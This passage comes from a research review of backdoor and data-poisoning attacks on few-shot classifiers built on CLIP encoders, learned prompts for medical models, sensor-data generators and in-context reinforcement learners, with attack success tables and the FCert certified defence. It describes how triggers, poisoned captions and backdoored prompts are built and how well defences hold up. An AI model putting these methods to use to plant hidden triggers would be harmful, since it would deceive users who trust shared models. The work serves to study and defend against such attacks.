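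The comparison also lacks a test of how much the poison adds to the patch. FLBA's patch only moves features away from their usual position, so on a model with a clean support set it should favour no particular target. An attacker who knows the extractor could instead optimise a patch to imitate the target class, which might work much better on a clean model. TUAP's trigger is similar to such a patch. Its ASR of 34.8% on Baseline++ suggests that the patch is not enough there, but some of its 77.1% on MAML could come from the patch alone.

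Assuming the attacker knows the extractor is more realistic when many people build on the same published model. FLBA succeeded more often on most of the encoders from CLIP, a large published model trained on images and text, than on extractors trained on mini-ImageNet.

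## 2024 to 2026: few-shot classifiers on large pre-trained encoders

Many few-shot classifiers now start from a large published encoder such as CLIP instead of a small network trained on episodes. This change has not made the support set safer. FLBA, which hides its poison in faint changes to the support images, succeeded almost every time on two of CLIP's encoders. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) proves a limit on the damage a few poisoned images can do, but the guarantee does not cover a poisoned encoder or a trigger in the query image. Two backdoor studies from 2026 use "few-shot" for training on a few examples of fixed classes, so they do not test whether a backdoor survives a change of classes.

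### How an encoder replaces meta-training

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, so that each picture's vector lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. This training does not use episodes or numbered classes.

A user can build a classifier from CLIP without any labelled pictures. The user encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a wolf" for each class, and the classifier picks the phrase most similar to the query image. A few examples can improve on this, and Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, describe several ways to use them. The simplest is to average the support images' features into prototypes, as a prototypical network does. Linear probing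 trains a new head on the features. Other methods combine pictures and text, for example by giving class k the score

f(x) · (wₖ + αₖ tₖ)

Here f(x) is the feature vector of the query image, tₖ is the text vector of the class name, and training on the support set determines wₖ and αₖ. In prompt learning, the user trains a few vectors that replace the words "a photo of a".

All these methods can leave the encoder frozen, and latent backdoors survived under that condition. Researchers now use episodes mainly for testing, still drawing five classes and a few pictures of each. But the classes are new only to the classifier. CLIP's training data probably included many pictures of wolves and bowls, whereas a network trained on the 64 training classes of mini-ImageNet was given no examples of the test classes.

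An attacker can poison the encoder's training data, publish a poisoned encoder, or alter the support set. Learned prompts give the attacker another opportunity because they are small files that are easy to share.

### Backdoors in the encoder

An attacker poisons CLIP's training data by adding images that contain a trigger and pairing them with captions about the target class. According to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), the image encoder then learns a shortcut that maps any image with the trigger towards the target caption's vector.

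In episodic training, class numbers change between tasks, which hinders an attacker. A backdoor tied to a word in CLIP avoids this problem because a word such as "umbrella" has the same meaning in every task. If a later user includes umbrellas among the classes and classifies images with the text vectors, the backdoor should work whatever number the class has. A user who builds prototypes from photographs alone is at risk only if triggered images are also close to photographs of umbrellas in feature space. That is plausible, since training pulls photographs towards their captions, but it needs a separate test.

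Researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker can control. In *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), the attacker can add image-caption pairs but cannot change the training process. In *BadCLIP++* (2026), the attacker publishes the model and controls all of its training.

Even the weaker attacker may be able to plant an effective backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) review attacks on encoders that learn by comparing similar and dissimilar examples, as CLIP does. They report that poisoning under 0.1% of the training data can give an ASR above 90%, and that classifiers built on the encoder inherit the backdoor. These classifiers can have different classes from the encoder's original task, but the attacker still has to choose a target. The review contains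 no few-shot experiments, so it doesn't show how well such a backdoor works when the user has only 25 pictures.

Repairing a poisoned encoder takes far more data than a few-shot user has. Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, trained a CLIP model on 3 million pairs and added 1,500 poisoned ones, about 0.05%, with "umbrella" as the target. Their defence compares the objects that the poisoned model recognises in an image with those that a separate segmentation model finds. A mismatch suggests a trigger, and the method detected 87% to 90% of triggers. The defender then fine-tunes the encoder on clean pairs, chosen to include more of the affected classes. This took 100,000 pairs, whereas a 5-way 5-shot support set contains 25 images. An organisation that publishes encoders could do this, but a few-shot user has to trust the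 publisher.

### FLBA on CLIP's encoders

To poison a support set, an attacker only needs to know which encoder the victim will use and doesn't need access to the encoder's training. Liu and colleagues tested FLBA on four of CLIP's image encoders with mini-ImageNet tasks. The last row gives their main result for Baseline++ with a 12-layer network trained on mini-ImageNet.

| Encoder | ASR (%) | Benign accuracy (%) |
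|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 99.9 | 95.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.8 | 95.9 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 94.4 | 86.6 |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 81.8 | 91.1 |
| Small network, mini-ImageNet | 89.1 | 65.5 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the stronger results to CLIP's larger training set. In their view, CLIP separates the classes well, so the attacker can find a patch that moves an image's features far outside the normal range. The head can then learn the trigger without confusing it with ordinary variation.

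The results for the two ResNets fit this explanation less well. All four CLIP encoders were trained on the same data, yet their attack success rates span 18 points. ResNet-101 is more accurate than ResNet-50 but harder to attack, and its ASR is below that of the small network. The encoder's architecture may therefore matter as much as the size of the training set. Liu and colleagues did not test their explanation directly by measuring how far the patch moves features in each encoder.

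They also give no accuracy for the CLIP classifiers without poison, so it is unknown how much the attack lowers accuracy. An accuracy of 95% could still be several points below normal, although a victim would have little reason to be dissatisfied with it. They did not run older attacks such as BadNets on CLIP, apply the patch to a classifier with a clean support set, or prepare the poison on one CLIP encoder and use it on another. The last test would matter in practice, because an attacker may know that the victim uses CLIP without knowing which version.

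### FCert: a limit on the influence of a few images

The earlier detectors look for signs of poisoning, so an attacker who knows the signs can try to avoid them. FCert instead modifies the classification rule so that a small number of support images cannot change the prediction, whatever they contain.

Wang and colleagues assume a very strong attacker, who knows the clean support set, the classification rule and the encoder's weights. The attacker can replace images and labels freely, even if the changes are easy to see. The only restriction is the number of poisoned images, T, which applies to each class separately in what they call an individual attack and to all classes combined in a group attack. Each class still contains K images after poisoning, and the encoder is clean.

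To classify a query image, FCert follows four steps.

1. For each class, measure the distance between the query's features and those of each of the K support images.
2. Sort these distances and discard the K′ smallest and the K′ largest, where K′ is less than half of K.
3. Average the remaining distances. The result is the robust distance of the class.
4. Choose the class with the smallest robust distance.

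By default, K′ is as large as possible. With five images per class, K′ is 2 and the robust distance is the median. With ten, K′ is 4 and the robust distance is the mean of the middle two. With one or two images per class, the method discards nothing and so gives no protection.

The guarantee comes from working out the worst an attacker could do. Write the sorted distances for a class as d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ d_K, and suppose the attacker poisons T of its images, with T no larger than K′. To make the class look as far away as possible, the attacker replaces its T closest images with distant ones. The average then covers distances T places further up the original list. To make the class look as close as possible, the attacker does the opposite:

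highest possible robust distance = mean of dᵢ for i from K′+1+T to K−K′+T

lowest possible robust distance = mean of dᵢ for i from K′+1−T to K−K′−T

If the highest possible value for the predicted class is below the lowest possible value for every other class, no attack of that size can change the prediction. For a group attack, this must hold for every way of dividing the T images between the predicted class and another class.

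### A worked example

Suppose a user has five pictures of wolves and five of crabs, and the query image has these distances from them:

- **Wolf:** 2, 3, 4, 5, 9
- **Crab:** 8, 9, 10, 11, 12

The median is 4 for wolf and 10 for crab, so FCert predicts "wolf". If the attacker poisons one picture in each class, the wolf median can rise to 5 and the crab median can fall to 9, so the prediction doesn't change. With two poisoned pictures in each class, the wolf median can reach 9 and the crab median 8, which changes the prediction to "crab". FCert therefore certifies this prediction against an individual attack on at most one picture per class.

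In a group attack, the attacker can divide two poisoned pictures between the classes in three ways. Poisoning two wolves gives medians of 9 and 10, poisoning one picture of each class gives 5 and 9, and poisoning two crabs gives 4 and 8. "Wolf" wins each time, so the certificate covers two poisoned pictures in total.

A rule that averaged all five distances would be much easier to attack. The averages are 4.6 for wolf and 10 for crab. Replacing the closest wolf picture with a single poisoned picture at a distance of 40 would raise the wolf average to 12.2 and change the prediction.

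Wang and colleagues also prove that no larger certificate is possible for this rule without further assumptions. If the attacker can poison one more image than the certificate allows (one more per class in an individual attack), some attack changes the prediction or produces a tie.

The certificate covers every support set that differs from the user's by at most T images. If the user's set contains T poisoned images, the clean original is one of the sets covered, so the user gets the prediction the clean set would have given, even without having that set.

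### Certified accuracy

A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the prediction will not change. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of query images that the classifier labels correctly and whose predictions are certified against at least T poisoned images. Accuracy cannot fall below this figure if an attacker poisons at most T images.

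Lai and colleagues measured it for 5-way 10-shot tasks with CLIP. T is the total number of poisoned images out of 50. They compared FCert, DPA and their own method, LeFCert. DPA splits the support set into separate groups, builds a classifier from each and takes a majority vote. CIFAR-FS and tieredImageNet contain photographs of many kinds of objects, and CUB contains photographs of birds. All values are percentages.

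| Dataset | Method | No poison | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | DPA | 88 | 86 | 60 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88 | 84 | 72 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98 | 98 | 96 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | DPA | 88 | 82 | 66 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 92 | 88 | 70 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 98 | 96 | 92 | 0 |
| CUB | DPA | 94 | 92 | 66 | 0 |
| CUB | FCert | 96 | 88 | 66 | 0 |
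| CUB | LeFCert | 96 | 94 | 84 | 0 |

FCert guarantees the correct answer for about 70% of queries when three images are poisoned, but for none when five are. This is because an attacker can put all five in one class, where FCert discards only the four smallest and four largest distances.

Each figure comes from only 50 query images, so one image changes it by two points. FCert's lead over DPA is clear only on CIFAR-FS with three poisoned images. Wang and colleagues, who also tested the individual attack and other numbers of classes and shots, found FCert consistently better than earlier certified methods. Lai and colleagues ran a larger test, with 100 query images per class from a single task. With four poisoned images, FCert's certified accuracy was 37% on CIFAR-FS and 49% on tieredImageNet.

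LeFCert does better because it also uses the class names. It adds a term based on the distance between the query image and the text vector for the class, with a weight that depends on the support images. An attacker who poisons these images can influence the weight but not the text vector. Using class names might also make FLBA harder, since Liu and colleagues attacked only CLIP's image encoders.

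A certified figure is a worst case, and actual attacks may do less damage. Wang and colleagues tested one attack on 15-way 15-shot bird tasks, with FCert discarding the five smallest and five largest distances. Accuracy was 98.0% without poison and 94.0% with four poisoned images in every class. It fell to 53.6% with six and to zero with eight, which made poisoned images the majority in every class.

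Lai and colleagues also considered an attacker who can make only small changes to the poisoned images. The version of their method for this case adds noise to the images and then removes it with an image-generating model. It still certified 62% of tieredImageNet queries with five poisoned images and 28% with nine, but only if the total change to an image, measured as the length of the vector of pixel changes, was at most 0.1. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224 image by FLBA's limit of 8/255 would give a length of about 12, so the certificate covers far smaller changes than FLBA can make. In a timing test, this version took about an hour for work that LeFCert finished in five seconds.

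### When the guarantee does not apply

With five images per class, FCert can protect a prediction only if no more than two images in any class are poisoned. FLBA in its full form alters every support image, far more than FCert can tolerate. The guarantee suits a user who combines images from several sources. A user who gets all five images of a rare disease from one stranger has no guarantee for that class.

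Reviewers of the FCert paper questioned whether poisoned support sets are generally a realistic threat. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may have no opportunity to poison the images when a user collects a few from a trusted source.

The certificate also applies to only one query image. If an attacker adds a trigger to that image, its distances change and the certificate no longer applies. The user could compute a new certificate for the triggered image, but it would guarantee only that the prediction matches the one a clean support set would have given. That prediction may already be wrong if the trigger moves the image's features close to the target class.

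A poisoned encoder makes this worse. If the encoder gives triggered images the same features as images of the target class, most of their distances to the target's clean support images would be small, and FCert could certify the attacker's answer even with several poisoned support images. The certificate would still be mathematically correct, since the support images did not cause the error. Wang and colleagues assume an encoder from a trusted provider and leave both problems to future work. For triggered queries, they suggest combining FCert with a certified defence against changes to the input.

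### Backdoors in learned prompts

Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, studied backdoors in the prompts that adapt medical image-text models to a diagnosis task. They used BAPLe, an attack from 2024 that freezes both encoders and trains only the prompt vectors and a faint noise pattern. The attacker chooses both to minimise

L(clean images, true classes) + L(triggered images, target class)

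The trigger combines noise that changes each pixel by at most 8/255 with a fixed patch of 24 by 24 pixels in the corner. The attacker poisons 5% of the training images. A victim either sends clean images to a malicious company that trains the prompt or downloads a finished prompt from a public repository.

"Few-shot" here means the prompt is trained on 32 images per class. The classes, which are types of disease or tissue, are the same in training and testing. The attacker also completes the adaptation before the victim receives the prompt, which makes the attack much easier than planting a backdoor that must survive the victim's own adaptation.

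The table gives results for five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The first three datasets contain chest X-rays and the other two contain tissue images. BadNets uses an ordinary fixed patch. The last column gives BAPLe's ASR after a defence called DePLe. All values are percentages, and the ASR excludes images that truly belong to the target class.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, clean prompt / BAPLe | ASR, BadNets | ASR, BAPLe | ASR after DePLe |
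|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 82.2 / 81.3 | 51.0 | 99.6 | 5.1 |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 58.5 / 47.2 | 28.4 | 99.1 | 19.2 |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 84.3 / 84.1 | 97.5 | 100 | 54.4 |
| PLIP, Kather | 90.8 / 87.8 | 60.1 | 98.2 | 21.2 |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 90.6 / 90.3 | 51.8 | 82.0 | 66.4 |

BAPLe usually preserved accuracy, but on MedCLIP with the MIMIC dataset, accuracy fell by 11 points. On BioMedCLIP, a simple patch was almost as successful as BAPLe. The comparison doesn't include the attack success rate for triggered images with a clean prompt, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the trigger alone.

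Backdoored prompts sometimes worked on a different model. Khan and colleagues moved both the prompt and the noise from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, and the ASR stayed within ten points of an attack trained directly on BioMedCLIP. The attack weakened considerably in the opposite direction, possibly because BioMedCLIP is easier to attack, as the BadNets results suggest. FLBA's poison transferred much less well, but its attacker has to predict how an unknown encoder will learn from the altered pictures, while a prompt attacker supplies a prompt that has already been trained.

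DePLe assumes that the defender has a small set of clean images. The defender trains a new prompt on them and pushes its class vectors away from those of the suspect prompt. Write tᵢ and tᵢ′ for the text vectors of class i under the new and the suspect prompt. The defender minimises

L(clean images, true classes) − mean of ‖tᵢ′ − tᵢ‖² over the classes

This worked well on MedCLIP with COVID images but left an ASR above 50% in four of the 12 combinations. The encoder may respond to the trigger regardless of the prompt. A defender with clean images could also discard the suspect prompt and train an ordinary new one, much as a user can reset a poisoned head. Khan and colleagues report that clean accuracy no longer improves if training ignores the suspect prompt, but their main results do not include the ASR for that case.

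### Sensor data and the number of shots

*CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih, 2026) describes an attack on a system that identifies activities from body-worn motion sensors. Such recordings are scarce, so developers may use a generative model to produce more from a text description. The attacker manipulates the description, for example by writing "An old man is running" for a recording of walking. The generator then produces altered recordings that plant a backdoor in the activity classifier. The attacker activates the backdoor by passing a new recording through the same generator.

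On Skoda, a dataset of movements by car-factory workers, the average attack success rate rose from 60% to 90% as the number of shots increased from 5 to 20. A shot is one training recording of an activity. Training and testing use the same activities, so this result, like the one for BAPLe++, does not cover new classes.

The increase does not mean that larger support sets are more vulnerable in general. The attacker always poisoned 10% of the data, so four times as many shots also meant about four times as many poisoned recordings. Holding that number constant would separate the two effects. The attack also reduced the classifier's performance on clean data. With ten shots, its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.96 on Skoda and from 0.93 to 0.87 on a dataset of everyday activities.

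### Poisoned examples in a model's context

Some models adapt through in-context learning, which means they read examples as part of their input instead of changing weights or computing prototypes. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) explicitly treat this as a form of meta-learning in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. They trained a small transformer on many simple decision problems so that it could solve a new one from its record of past choices and rewards. This record serves as a support set, although the model collects it during the task.

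In each problem, the model chose 500 times among five options with different average rewards. In about 40% of the steps, the attacker changed the reward the model saw. Regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option, so lower is better. The table compares the ordinary transformer, a transformer trained against attackers, and Thompson sampling (a standard hand-designed method). Each attack targets the method in its row.

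| Method | Regret without attack | Regret under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| Transformer trained against attackers | 13.0 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 |

Poisoning the context made the ordinary transformer's regret about five times as large. Training against attackers removed most of the damage and only slightly worsened performance without an attack. But when the attacker could adapt to the model's past choices, the regret of the transformer trained this way rose to 88.1. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1 but raised regret without an attack to 21.3.

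This attack lowers general performance, like those of Oldewage and colleagues, and has no trigger or target class. The test problems were new but resembled those used in training. The defence also requires training problems for which the best choice is known, and the experiments used a small specialised transformer, so the figures do not apply directly to examples in a language model's prompt.
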